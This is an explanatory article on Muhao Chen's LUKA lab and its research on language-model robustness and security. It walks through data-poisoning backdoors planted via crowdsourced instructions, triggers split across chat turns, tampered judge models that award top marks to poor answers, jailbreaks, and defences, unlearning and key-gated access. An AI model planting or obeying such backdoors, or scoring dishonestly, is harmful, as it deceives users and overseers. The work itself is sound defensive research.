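# Muhao Chen's LUKA lab: its students and their research on language model security

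## The lab and its early work on robustness, 2020 to 2023

The Language Understanding and Knowledge Acquisition (LUKA) lab is a university research group in natural language processing, the study of software that reads and writes human language. Muhao Chen started it at the University of Southern California (USC) in about 2020 and now runs it from the University of California, Davis. The lab first worked on knowledge acquisition, which means extracting facts from ordinary text and putting them into structured form, such as a record of who founded which company. Much of its early research concerned models that reached right answers for wrong reasons. From 2023 the lab increasingly studied how people deliberately exploit such weaknesses.

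### Chen and his students

Chen received his bachelor's degree from Fudan University in Shanghai in 2014 and his doctorate in computer science from UCLA in 2019. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher in the University of Pennsylvania's Cognitive Computation Group, which later published an *Interview with Muhao Chen (CCG 2019-2020)* (2025). After that year, USC hired him as an assistant research professor. His staff page at USC's Information Sciences Institute, *Muhao Chen*, lists his interests there as learning from structured data and acquiring knowledge from text with little human labelling.

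Chen's *Research Statement* (2025) dates his hiring by UC Davis to November 2023. According to UC Davis' *New Assistant Professor Aims to Make AI Safe and Secure*, the lab would continue at both universities until its student researchers graduated or transferred. By July 2025, it had five PhD graduates and nine current doctoral students, and about 20 undergraduates and master's students had spent time there. The Future of Life Institute's more recent profile, *Muhao Chen*, lists him as an associate professor.

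Eight students appear repeatedly in the work on robustness and security. The LUKA Lab roster of mid-2025 gives their roles but not their joining dates, so early joint papers and fellowship years are the best guide to when each arrived. Wenxuan Zhou, a doctoral student at USC, was publishing with Chen by April 2021 and in May 2023 became one of the lab's first two PhD graduates. Fei Wang, whom Chen and Aram Galstyan advised together at USC, has joint papers with Chen from 2021 on and passed his dissertation defence in October 2024. Nan Xu, also a USC doctoral student, led one of the lab's papers in 2022. James Y. Huang was publishing with Chen by 2022 and was still a doctoral candidate with a USC address in mid-2025. Qin Liu, another doctoral candidate, was publishing with the group by 2024.

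The other three began as undergraduates. Jiashu Xu held USC's CURVE fellowship in 2021–22 and had a paper with Chen by 2022. Wenjie (Jacky) Mo held the same fellowship in 2023 and went on to a doctorate at UC Davis under Chen and Zhe Zhao. Terry Tong held a Provost's Fellowship in 2024.

Judging by its news page, the LUKA Lab changed subject roughly between mid-2022 and late 2023. The lab announced a Cisco award for research on robust knowledge extraction in June 2022 and a conference tutorial on the security and privacy of large language models in October 2023.

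### Shortcuts, backdoors and other terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, or token. People use it to answer questions and follow instructions. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The lab's early papers mostly used smaller, related models that read a text and pick a label from a fixed list.

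Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are noisy, altered or unlike its training data. Shortcuts, also known as spurious correlations, often reduce robustness. They are surface features that predict the label in the training data but are not the real reason for it. For example, suppose nearly every film review that mentions popcorn in the training data is favourable. A classifier can score well on that data by looking for the word "popcorn", but it will then misjudge an unfavourable review that mentions it.

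Real datasets contain many spurious cues. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Doing this properly requires the premise. Yet in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small model that received only the hypothesis reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer and 89.4% for the same model with both sentences. This shows that the hypotheses contain cues to the answer, but not how much the model with both sentences relies on them.

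A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model during training, that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might add film reviews to the training data that all contain the word "marmalade" and are all labelled favourable. The trained classifier then works normally on other reviews but marks any review containing "marmalade" as favourable, regardless of the rest of the text. Planting harmful examples in the training data is called data poisoning. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the classifier marks 90 of 100 negative reviews containing "marmalade" as favourable, the rate is 90%.

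Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on tasks written as instructions with desired answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. A guardrail is a separate model or rule that checks inputs or outputs for harmful content. Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. A product of experts (PoE) combines two models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, if the two models give one answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the only alternative 0.2 and 0.4, the products are 0.48 and 0.08. The combined probability of the first answer is then 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86.

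### Recognising unfamiliar input

A classifier with a fixed list of labels assigns one of them to every input, even when none fits. A film-review classifier given a question about train times will still return "positive" or "negative", often with high probability. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution (OOD), and in 2021 the usual test was to flag any input whose most likely label had a low probability. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) sought a better test in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*. (This Liu is Fangyu Liu of Cambridge, not the lab's Qin Liu. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models.) They used only familiar data for training, because nobody can list in advance every kind of unfamiliar input.

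Just before it picks a label, the model has turned the text into a list of *d* numbers, *h*, which one can picture as a point in space. The method reshapes that space. It adds to ordinary training a penalty, the margin-based contrastive loss, with two parts for each example *i* in a training batch of *M*:

pull(i) = the average of ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖² over the other examples p in the same class

push(i) = the average of max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²) over the examples n in other classes

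The margin loss adds a pull term and a push term over the whole batch and divides the sum by *d* × *M*. The pull term draws each class into a tight cluster, while the push term penalises examples of different classes only when they lie closer together than the margin ξ. Zhou and his co-authors had no good way to tune ξ by hand without unfamiliar data, so they set it to the largest squared distance between any two examples of the same class in the batch. They hypothesised that whatever separates the known classes from one another would also separate them from unfamiliar data.

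The trained model then needs a score for new input. For each class *j* the method computes the average point μⱼ, and for all classes together a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely familiar examples spread in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

score = the minimum over j of (h − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁺ (h − μⱼ)

where Σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ. A gap counts for more in a direction in which familiar examples hardly vary. A high score marks the input as unfamiliar.

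The tests used RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model from 2019, trained in turn on two sets of film reviews, a set of questions sorted by type and a set of newsgroup posts sorted by topic. Text from other tasks served as the unfamiliar input. The table gives averages over the four training sets. "False acceptance" is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

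| Training | Score | AUROC | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest label probability | 94.1 | 35.0% |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis distance | 98.5 | 7.3% |
| With margin loss | Highest label probability | 93.0 | 33.7% |
| With margin loss | Mahalanobis distance | 99.5 | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the distance score, which other researchers introduced in 2018 to detect unfamiliar input and which needs no special training. The new loss helps a good deal when used with the distance score, but hardly at all with the old score. It changed accuracy on the main task by no more than half a percentage point on any dataset.

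The method did much worse on a harder test, in which Zhou and colleagues held back one class from a dataset, trained on the rest, and tested whether the model could detect the missing class. AUROC fell to 76.6 on the questions and 78.5 on the newsgroup posts, and on the questions the margin loss raised false acceptance from 56.1% to 61.3%. In 2025 Chen described detection as "near-perfect", which was accurate for text from a different task, but posts on a new topic within the same newsgroups usually went undetected.

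### Familiar input, wrong reason

Distance scores do not help when the input looks ordinary but the model relies on a shortcut. Chen's group constantly met this problem in knowledge extraction, where labelled data are scarce and pretrained models already carry many associations. According to Chen, models would "guess" an answer that had nothing to do with the input text.

Xu, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does Your Model Classify Entities Reasonably?*, examined the problem in entity typing, the task of choosing words that describe what a phrase in a sentence refers to. In a sentence about someone reading *Treasure Island*, the right types include "book" and "novel". A model that outputs "island" has relied on a word in the title instead of the context. Nan Xu and her co-authors sorted such failures into six biases: mention-context, lexical overlapping (as in the *Treasure Island* example),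 named entity, pronoun, dependency and overgeneralization bias. Each bias suggests its own way to alter a sentence to test whether a model depends on that shortcut.

The group used the same alterations to fix the problem, adding counterfactual examples to the training set. These are changed versions of existing sentences in which the shortcut no longer leads to the right label. Models trained on the enlarged set did better on both the original test data and test data from which the group had removed the biases. The gain on the original data matters because a model can easily become less biased by becoming worse at everything.

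Training on counterfactual data can also make models less robust. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) studied natural language inference, where models tend to read "no" or "not" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. The altered examples contained that pattern even more often than the originals because the edits were too similar to one another. Models trained on them did worse on tests designed to catch the pattern than models trained on the same number of unaltered examples. This does not refute Xu's result, which was on a different task, entity typing, but it does mean that a fix aimed at six known biases is not guaranteed to work on others. Researchers were still extending the method in 2025, when *CoBA* tried to counter several biases at once.

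Names are the hardest of these shortcuts to remove, because they usually carry real information. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's main models, the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether it described Gates as a "founder" or a "visitor" of Microsoft. GPT-3.5 answered "founder", which is true of Gates but not stated in the sentence.

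An obvious remedy is to hide the names, but a model that cannot tell a person from a city has lost something it needs. Chen and Zhou had already tried another in 2022, with Yiwei Wang and colleagues, in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022). Their method, CoRE, compares the prediction from the full sentence with the prediction from the names alone, and so isolates what the context contributes. The 2023 paper starts from a formula in causal statistics for the effect of a text *X* on a label *Y* with the influence of the particular entity *E* averaged out:

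P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E) P(E)

Statisticians call this a backdoor adjustment, which is unrelated to backdoors in security. Estimating it through an entire neural network is difficult. Wang and colleagues argued that one can intervene at the input instead, because a shortcut blocked there cannot reach later layers.

For models whose internals are open, they replaced the numbers that represent a name with a blend of that name and similar ones. The method finds the name's nearest neighbours and the smallest region that encloses them all. The replacement is a random point in that region during training and the region's centre when the model is in use. Blending Gates with Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, for example, should preserve the information that he works in technology but remove the information that he founded Microsoft. This example is somewhat idealised, because the models had no single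 representation for a whole name and the method in practice blended word fragments with their three nearest neighbours.

The experiments covered relation extraction (the founder-or-visitor task) and reading comprehension. They tested each model on ordinary data and then on data with the names changed. Relation extraction is scored by F1, which balances missed relations against false ones, and reading comprehension by the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

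| Treatment of names | Relations: ordinary / changed names (F1) | Reading: ordinary / changed names (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 / 62.3 | 79.1 / 63.1 |
| Masked | 61.4 / 61.9 | 75.7 / 62.9 |
| Swapped at random for the same type | 66.6 / 65.8 | 76.4 / 70.8 |
| CoRE | 71.3 / 61.2 | not tested |
| Blended with neighbours | 70.8 / 68.0 | 77.0 / 72.2 |

The paper's headline gains of 5.7 and 9.1 points are over an untreated model. Compared with random swapping, a much simpler method, blending gains 2.2 and 1.4 points on changed names, though it also loses less performance on ordinary text. CoRE did slightly worse on changed names than the untreated model. Wang and his co-authors attribute this to a design meant for balanced classes and to tuning on data with a different mix of names.

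With GPT-3.5, the researchers could change only the prompt. They replaced each name with a placeholder, had the model suggest two similar names, and told it that the placeholder could be any of the three. Without detailed task instructions, this method beat the best rival prompt by 20.5 points on reading comprehension. On relation extraction, it cut the memorization ratio by 17.6 points. That ratio is the frequency of the old, memorised answer divided by the combined frequency of the old answer and the correct new one. Every test case was built so that the text contradicted what the model had memorised, so the figures are weak evidence of how the method performs on everyday questions.

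Two follow-up experiments are more instructive than the main result. When the researchers left the placeholders undefined, the memorization ratio dropped to zero, but F1 also fell, from 71.8 to 37.9, because the model had very little information left to use. When they defined the placeholders but listed people and companies in matching order, memorization rose again, because the model could still pair Gates with Microsoft by position even though their names had been removed.

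These results are for RoBERTa and GPT-3.5, so the scores are not a measure of current models. Wang was still using the ideas behind them in *From Risks to Resilience*, a research statement written around the end of his doctorate. It groups unknown biases with backdoors and describes defences that use the attention and prediction patterns common to both. The popcorn in the reviews, the "island" in the title and the fame of Bill Gates all entered the training data by accident, whereas a backdoor is a shortcut that someone plants on purpose.

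## Backdoors and defences against them, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Chen's group released two papers on backdoors, which are shortcuts deliberately planted in a model. The first showed that an attacker needs little access to put a backdoor into an instruction-tuned model. The second presented a defence adapted from a method for countering accidental shortcuts.

### Poisoned instructions

Organisations often crowdsource instruction-tuning data, so strangers write part of it. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, studied what a dishonest contributor could achieve. (This is Jiashu Xu; Nan Xu led the work on entity typing.) The attacker can change the instructions in a small share of the training examples, only 1% in some tests, but cannot change the texts or labels or control the training. Since every label stays correct, a person checking the data for mistakes would probably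 notice nothing. The altered instruction then serves as the trigger, and the attacker can attach it to any new text.

The main tests used Flan-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google. The strongest version of the attack succeeded on 99.3% of film reviews, 94.5% of forum posts checked for hate speech, 88.5% of tweets sorted by emotion and 99.1% of questions sorted by type. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. The average success rate was 95.4%, against 46.0% for the best earlier attack, which alters the texts instead of the instructions. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Xu and his co-authors required the earlier attacks to keep correct labels. Several of those attacks succeed more than 95% of the time when the attacker can also change labels and poison more of the data.

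Models poisoned on one dataset also gave the attacker's label on 15 others, which covered six kinds of task and contained no poisoned examples. A model that had learned to answer "yes" when asked whether a review was positive might also answer "yes" when asked whether one sentence followed from another. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor, so anyone who downloaded a poisoned model and fine-tuned it would still have a poisoned model. When the researchers trained each poisoned model on another of the four datasets, the attack still worked 74% to 100% of the time. They describe this as no significant decrease, which is a little generous, since one rate fell from 99.3% to 78.9%.

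### Letting a small model absorb the trigger

Many defences of the time looked for suspicious words. ONION, for example, deletes each word in turn and checks whether the rest of the sentence becomes more natural. This works when the trigger is a rare word, but not when it is a sentence structure, because then no single word is out of place. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), a defence that does not try to find the trigger. It is based on the observation that a backdoor is usually easier to learn than the real task.

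DPoE trains two models together on the poisoned data. The main model is the one the defender wants to use. The small model consists of only the first few layers of the same network, so it can learn simple patterns but has trouble with difficult ones. For each training example, the method combines their predictions:

p_combined = softmax(log p_main + β log p_small)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. With β = 1 the formula is the plain product of experts, and a larger β gives the small model more influence. Training adjusts both models to make the combined prediction match the recorded label. Afterwards the defender throws the small model away and keeps the main one.

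Suppose there are two labels and β = 1. A training example contains the trigger and carries the poisoned label. The main model has not learned the trigger and gives that label a probability of 0.5. The small model has learned it and gives 0.98. The products for the two labels are 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which sum to 0.50, so the combined probability of the poisoned label is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98.

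How much the main model learns from this example depends on the gradient, which measures how strongly training pushes on each of its logits. The training loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability given to the recorded label. For a softmax, the gradient of this loss on that label's logit has size 1 − p. If the main model were training alone, the gradient would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the combination it is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, or 25 times smaller. Because the small model already predicts the label, training barely pushes the main model to learn the trigger.

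On a clean example, the small model has no trigger to rely on. If it gives each label 0.5, the combined prediction equals the main model's own and the gradient stays at 0.5, so the main model learns the real task as well as it would without the small model. In practice, the small model also learns some of the real task, and the main model learns a little less from the examples that the small model finds easy.

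Blocking the trigger does not solve everything, because these attackers also change labels. A scathing review with the trigger goes into the data as "favourable", and a main model that ignores the trigger still sees a scathing review with the wrong label. Liu and colleagues tried four known remedies for wrong labels:

- R-Drop runs each example through the main model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and penalises any difference between the two predictions.
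- Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss that treats the model's own prediction as the truth and the recorded label as the guess.
- Re-weighting gives less weight to examples on which the small model is very confident, since these are probably poisoned.

The defender also has to choose β and other settings without knowing the trigger or having any clean data to test on. DPoE therefore builds two substitute test sets from the training data. It treats examples as poisoned if the small model is almost certain about them and the main model is doubtful, and as clean if the reverse is true. Good settings give the main model low accuracy on the first set, whose labels are mostly false, and high accuracy on the second.

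The main tests used BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, on film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. The attackers poisoned 5% of the data for word and sentence triggers and 20% for the other two attacks. The table gives attack success rates on the film reviews.

| Defence | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
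| ONION | 18.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 69.5% |
| Product of experts, no denoising | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| DPoE with R-Drop | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| None needed (clean training data) | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 20.6% |

The last row shows that even a model with no backdoor gives the attacker's label fairly often, because it makes ordinary mistakes and because the trigger changes the text. Much of the 23.0% that remains under DPoE is therefore probably ordinary error. Denoising also improved accuracy on clean text. With rare-word triggers in the offensive-tweet data, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 84.9%, slightly above the 83.5% of a model trained on clean data. None of the four remedies was best in every test. On news topics, label smoothing cut the success rate of the sentence-structure attack to 0.05%, while R-Drop left it at 11.3%.

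DPoE also worked on Llama 2 7B, a much larger model from Meta. Attacks still succeeded 7% to 20% of the time on film reviews and at most 9% of the time on offensive tweets. DPoE lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.5 points compared with the undefended model, so the paper's claim that defence no longer has to reduce accuracy holds better for BERT than for Llama.

The method is useless to someone who did not train the model, and Liu and co-authors tested it only on classification, not on writing text. It also fails if the trigger is too complicated for the small model's few layers to learn, because the main model then learns it.

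### Several triggers at once

The lab soon ran into that last problem. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, argued that one small model cannot absorb triggers as different as a rare word and a style of writing. Victoria Graf, then at Princeton, worked with the lab through a USC summer programme for undergraduates. Their method, Nested PoE, replaces the single small model with four and adds a gate, another small network that decides how much weight each of the four receives for a given input. The weights g₁ to g₄ sum to 1:

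q = g₁ log b₁ + g₂ log b₂ + g₃ log b₃ + g₄ log b₄

p_combined = softmax(log p_main + β q)

Here b₁ to b₄ are the predictions of the small models. The rest works as in DPoE, and the defender again keeps only the main model. Before the main training, the defender poisons a small clean dataset and uses it to train each small model to detect one type of trigger. The defender does not need to know the attacker's actual trigger, but must guess its type and have some clean data, which DPoE did not require. Training takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

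Graf and her co-authors reimplemented DPoE for comparison. In several tests their version did about as well as in the original paper, but on film reviews it did much worse against sentence-structure triggers and the mixture of three types. The table gives success rates with no defence, with DPoE and with Nested PoE.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
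| Sentence structure | 95.6 / 90.6 / 40.0% | 98.1 / 7.9 / 0.6% | 100 / 87.2 / 4.2% |
| Writing style | 86.4 / 85.1 / 61.3% | 84.1 / 82.7 / 0.6% | 59.6 / 58.1 / 28.8% |
| Three types mixed | 94.8 / 34.6 / 26.0% | 98.7 / 3.1 / 1.5% | 100 / 14.5 / 11.3% |
| Four types mixed, including style | 90.0 / 53.7 / 44.7% | 90.8 / 51.1 / 43.6% | 86.2 / 85.2 / 10.8% |

The first figure for DPoE is the most striking. On film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, DPoE left 90.6% of attacks working, compared with 23.0% in its own paper, with the same type of model and the same share of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues do not explain the difference. Two of the three also wrote the DPoE paper, so this is not an independent test, but they had no obvious reason to make their earlier method look bad. The most likely explanation is that DPoE is sensitive to its settings, and a defender who cannot see the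 trigger can only use the makeshift test data to choose them.

Nested PoE has a similar weakness. Skipping its practice stage cut the success rate of sentence-structure attacks from 40.0% to 12.9% on film reviews but raised it from 4.2% to 99.8% on question types. A defender would not know in advance which case applied. Writing style remained the hardest trigger to defend against, and the four-way mixture of triggers still succeeded more than 40% of the time on two of the three datasets.

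Both methods were also tested against fairly heavy poisoning. Doubling the share of poisoned film reviews made the mixed attack slightly less successful against Nested PoE, probably because the extra examples made the shortcut easier for the small models to learn. If so, an attacker who poisons only 1% of the data, as in some of Xu's tests, might be harder to stop.

### Defences for a finished model

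In September 2024 the lab published a survey of the field, *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*. Zhou, Ni and colleagues at City University of Hong Kong followed with *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), which concentrated on attackers who act during training and can see the model's internals. Most people who build on a commercial model have much less access, since they can only send it text and read the reply.

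Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, proposed putting several correctly solved examples of the task in the prompt before the user's text. A later version of Xu's attack paper reports that two examples per label cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from 96.5% to 48.6% in the largest Llama 2 model. Mo and his co-authors used five per label and got the best results when each came with a short explanation written by ChatGPT. In classifying questions by type, this cut the success rate of a sentence-structure attack on Llama 2 7B from 100% to 0.2%, though accuracy fell from 97.2% to 88.6%. On film reviews accuracy held up, but 40.5% of sentence-structure attacks and 52.9% of fixed-sentence attacks still worked. Translating the review into Chinese and back stopped slightly more of both attacks.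 The method also makes every query longer and requires the developer to know the task and have correct examples of it. Where the task is unknown, the developer can ask the model to reconsider its first answer, which cut the fixed-sentence attack's success rate from 100% to 30.7% in a test on Llama 3 8B.

In chatbots, an attacker can also split a trigger across a conversation. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to refuse harmless requests only after two separate messages had each contained part of the trigger. The attack succeeded between 63% and 99.7% of the time. A filter that measures each word's influence on the output almost never stopped it, since neither part has much effect alone. Their defence, which needs no second model, changes how the model picks its next token. It compares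 the final layer's prediction with that of whichever of the last eight layers differs most from it, and scores each token by log p_final − log p_earlier. This lowers the scores of tokens that the earlier layer already favoured. The correction is strongest at the start of a reply and then fades, because the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses. The defence left between 0.35% and 31.5% of attacks working and slightly reduced the quality of ordinary answers. ONION did better against rare words in one of the two models, Mistral 7B, but stopped only about half of the attacks that used people's names. In every test the attacker's goal was an unwanted refusal, so it is uncertain how well the defence would work against false or abusive answers.

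Many developers now use one language model, called a judge, to score the answers of another. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, found that someone who tampers with a judge's training can make it give a chosen model top marks for poor answers. Their best defence was to average the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model:

θ_merged = 0.5 θ_A + 0.5 θ_B

Developers already merge judges in this way to get one that can both grade single answers and choose between pairs, so the defence takes them little extra work. Against the strongest attack with a rare-word trigger, merging cut the success rate from 93.8% to zero and the average score from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.6, close to the 1.5 before the attack. Further training on clean data left the success rate at 6.3%, and Mo's demonstrations left it at 75.0%, although they were designed for tasks other than grading on a five-point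 scale. Chen is an author of both Mo's paper and this one. Arora and colleagues, outside the lab, had reported in 2024 that merging works as a backdoor defence on language tasks. The usual explanation is that averaging with a clean model dilutes the backdoor, but it is less obvious why merging should work when both judges are poisoned, as they were here. The test had only 80 prompts, and merging had uneven effects on normal behaviour. It raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores from 45.0% to 53.8% under the strongest attack, but lowered it from 55.0% to 35.0% under the weakest.

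### Backdoors as proof of ownership

A backdoor that survives further training is bad for users but useful to a company that wants to recognise its own model. Someone may take a model's released weights, fine-tune them and sell the result under another name, even if the licence forbids commercial use. Comparing the weights cannot reliably expose this, because fine-tuning can change them a little or a great deal. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Jiashu Xu, Fei Wang and their co-authors describe a method in which the publisher plants a harmless backdoor before release. The trigger is a secret key and the response is a fixed phrase. If a suspect model answers the key with that phrase, it probably descends from the publisher's. The lab later used secret keys for access control in SudoLM.

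Adding the fingerprint takes at most 60 training examples and, for Llama 2 13B, less than a minute on one graphics processor. The most reliable version also trains a small extra module, the adapter, which the publisher keeps private. To test a suspect model, the publisher combines that model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, with the adapter and the remaining weights of the original model. Xu and colleagues fingerprinted 11 models and fine-tuned them on ordinary datasets. All the keys still worked in each of the 51 resulting versions. With an older method that used a rare word as its trigger, at most 6% still worked.

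This check requires the suspect model's weights, so a copier who offers the model only as a web service can avoid it. Another version requires only sending prompts to the model. At first, this version lost more than half its keys in most models and harmed their general performance. Writing the key as part of a normal conversation and training the model only on the reply largely solved both problems. In a smaller test, every key survived in 11 of 12 fine-tuned models, and three-quarters survived in the other. But two of the 12 also gave the secret phrase for 20% and 36% of inputs that only resembled a key, which would make the key easier to guess.

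A dishonest publisher could also claim someone else's model, and preventing this may require a trusted third party to hold the keys, according to the paper. Fingerprints also face threats other than fine-tuning. Because a fingerprint is itself a backdoor, a defence that works without knowing the trigger, such as averaging the weights of two models, might erase it.

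## Jailbreaks, unlearning, access control and guardrails, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a backdoor, which requires tampering with a model's training, a jailbreak needs only a prompt. In *Cognitive Overload* (2024), first released in November 2023, Nan Xu, Wang and colleagues found that demanding prompts weakened the safety training of every model they tested and that existing defences did little to help. *RedCoder* (2025), on which Mo worked, automated such testing for coding models and got them to write insecure code more often than earlier methods had.

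Safety training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned, so a successful jailbreak can still extract it. The lab has tried to make models forget the sensitive material, to restrict who can unlock it, and to have a second model check inputs and outputs.

### Forgetting without changing the large model

The surest way to make a model forget something is to retrain it from scratch without that data, which is far too expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the trained model's weights, which a developer who rents a commercial model cannot do. Such a developer can put corrective examples in every prompt, but must keep the sensitive data to write them.

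Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used two copies of a small open model instead. One copy stays as it was and the other learns to forget. The difference between their logits is the effect of forgetting, and the method adds that difference to the logits of the large model:

logits = large + α(small after forgetting − small before)

The number α sets the strength of the correction and was 1 in the main experiments. Suppose someone asks for a private detail and the model has only two possible replies:

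| | Private answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 4 | 2 |
| Small model before forgetting | 3 | 1 |
| Small model after forgetting | 0 | 2 |
| Correction | −3 | +1 |
| Result | 1 | 3 |

When the logits are converted into probabilities, the private answer falls from 88% to 12%. The two small models should agree on a question unrelated to the forgotten data, so the correction is close to zero and the large model answers as before.

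Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so this is another product of experts:

P_combined ∝ P_large × (P_after / P_before)^α

Unlike in DPoE, the small models have to run alongside the large one for every token, which slows generation. Training changes only the copy that forgets, using the error in the combined prediction, so this copy learns the correction the large model needs.

The tests used TOFU, a benchmark with question-and-answer profiles of 200 invented authors. No model could know these people beforehand, so the researchers first taught the profiles to the large model, Llama 2 13B, and then tried to make it forget ten of them. The small models were Llama 2 7B. The comparison was with fine-tuning the large model directly, using the same four training objectives:

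- Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten.
- Gradient difference also raises the probability of answers to be kept.
- KL minimization penalises predictions that drift from those of the original model.
- Data relabeling trains the model to give replies such as "I don't have that information".

The table gives ROUGE scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. Where two figures appear, the first is for direct fine-tuning and the second for the offset method. Huang and co-authors tuned every method to match the retrained model on the forgotten authors, so the other columns show what else the model lost under each method.

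| Method | Forgotten authors | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retraining without the data | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.8 / 38.6 | 51.2 / 41.0 | 52.3 / 75.0 | 80.2 / 82.1 |
| Gradient difference | 38.9 / 38.1 | 56.8 / 53.4 | 61.4 / 60.6 | 80.4 / 83.2 |
| KL minimization | 39.8 / 39.6 | 53.0 / 46.1 | 55.8 / 80.4 | 83.3 / 84.9 |
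| Data relabeling | 38.1 / 36.3 | 85.0 / 72.4 | 82.5 / 78.7 | 87.7 / 86.9 |

The offset method preserved far more knowledge of real authors with two of the four objectives, but with all four it lost more of what the model should have remembered about the other invented authors. It did better in 12 of 16 comparisons on four standard tests of general ability, mostly by small margins. The paper's claim of "similar or even stronger performance" therefore holds for general knowledge but not for facts that closely resemble the forgotten ones. On those facts, both approaches fall well short of retraining.

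The main objection is that the large model still holds the data. In one of the paper's experiments, the model had learned that an invented author wrote about geology. Its output was "mythology" with α at 1, but "geology" again with α at 0.5 or 0.2. Anyone who can query the large model without the correction can get the private answer, so it is hard to see how the method would satisfy the legal right to be forgotten, which Huang and co-authors give as one reason for the work. The wrong answer is also a problem, because a fluent falsehood about a real person may do more harm than a refusal. Of the four objectives, only relabeling trains the model to decline, and it left the original answer with a probability score of 91.5, compared with 98.3 before unlearning and 15.2 after retraining.

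The method also needs the large model's full logits, which Huang and colleagues note commercial providers had begun to hide. The most likely user may therefore be the provider, which could keep one large model and a different small one for each deletion request. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) cites the paper as a 2025 article in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

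### A key for restricted knowledge

Some knowledge is worth keeping for certain users, such as details about prescription drugs that a doctor may need but a company would prefer not to give to everyone. In *SudoLM* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model to give restricted answers only when the prompt contains a secret key. The name comes from "sudo", a command that gives a user administrator rights on many computers. Chen wants language models to manage users' privileges much as an operating system does.

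The key works like the trigger of a harmless backdoor. It is a meaningless string of ten random tokens, which an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The model learns its significance through direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of training on pairs of replies in which one is preferred and the other rejected. For a restricted question with the key, the full answer is preferred and a refusal rejected. Without the key, the preference is reversed. For public questions, the full answer is always preferred. The loss for each pair is:

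loss = −log σ(β log [P(preferred) / P_ref(preferred)] − β log [P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected)])

P_ref is the probability under the model before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in brackets is log 4, σ gives 0.8 and the loss is 0.22.

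The researchers tested three Llama models on two kinds of restricted knowledge, medical questions from an online forum and 20 of TOFU's invented authors. On the medical questions, the models correctly chose whether to answer or refuse at least 99.7% of the time. With the key, Llama 3 8B scored 92.5 for the quality of its medical answers, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9.

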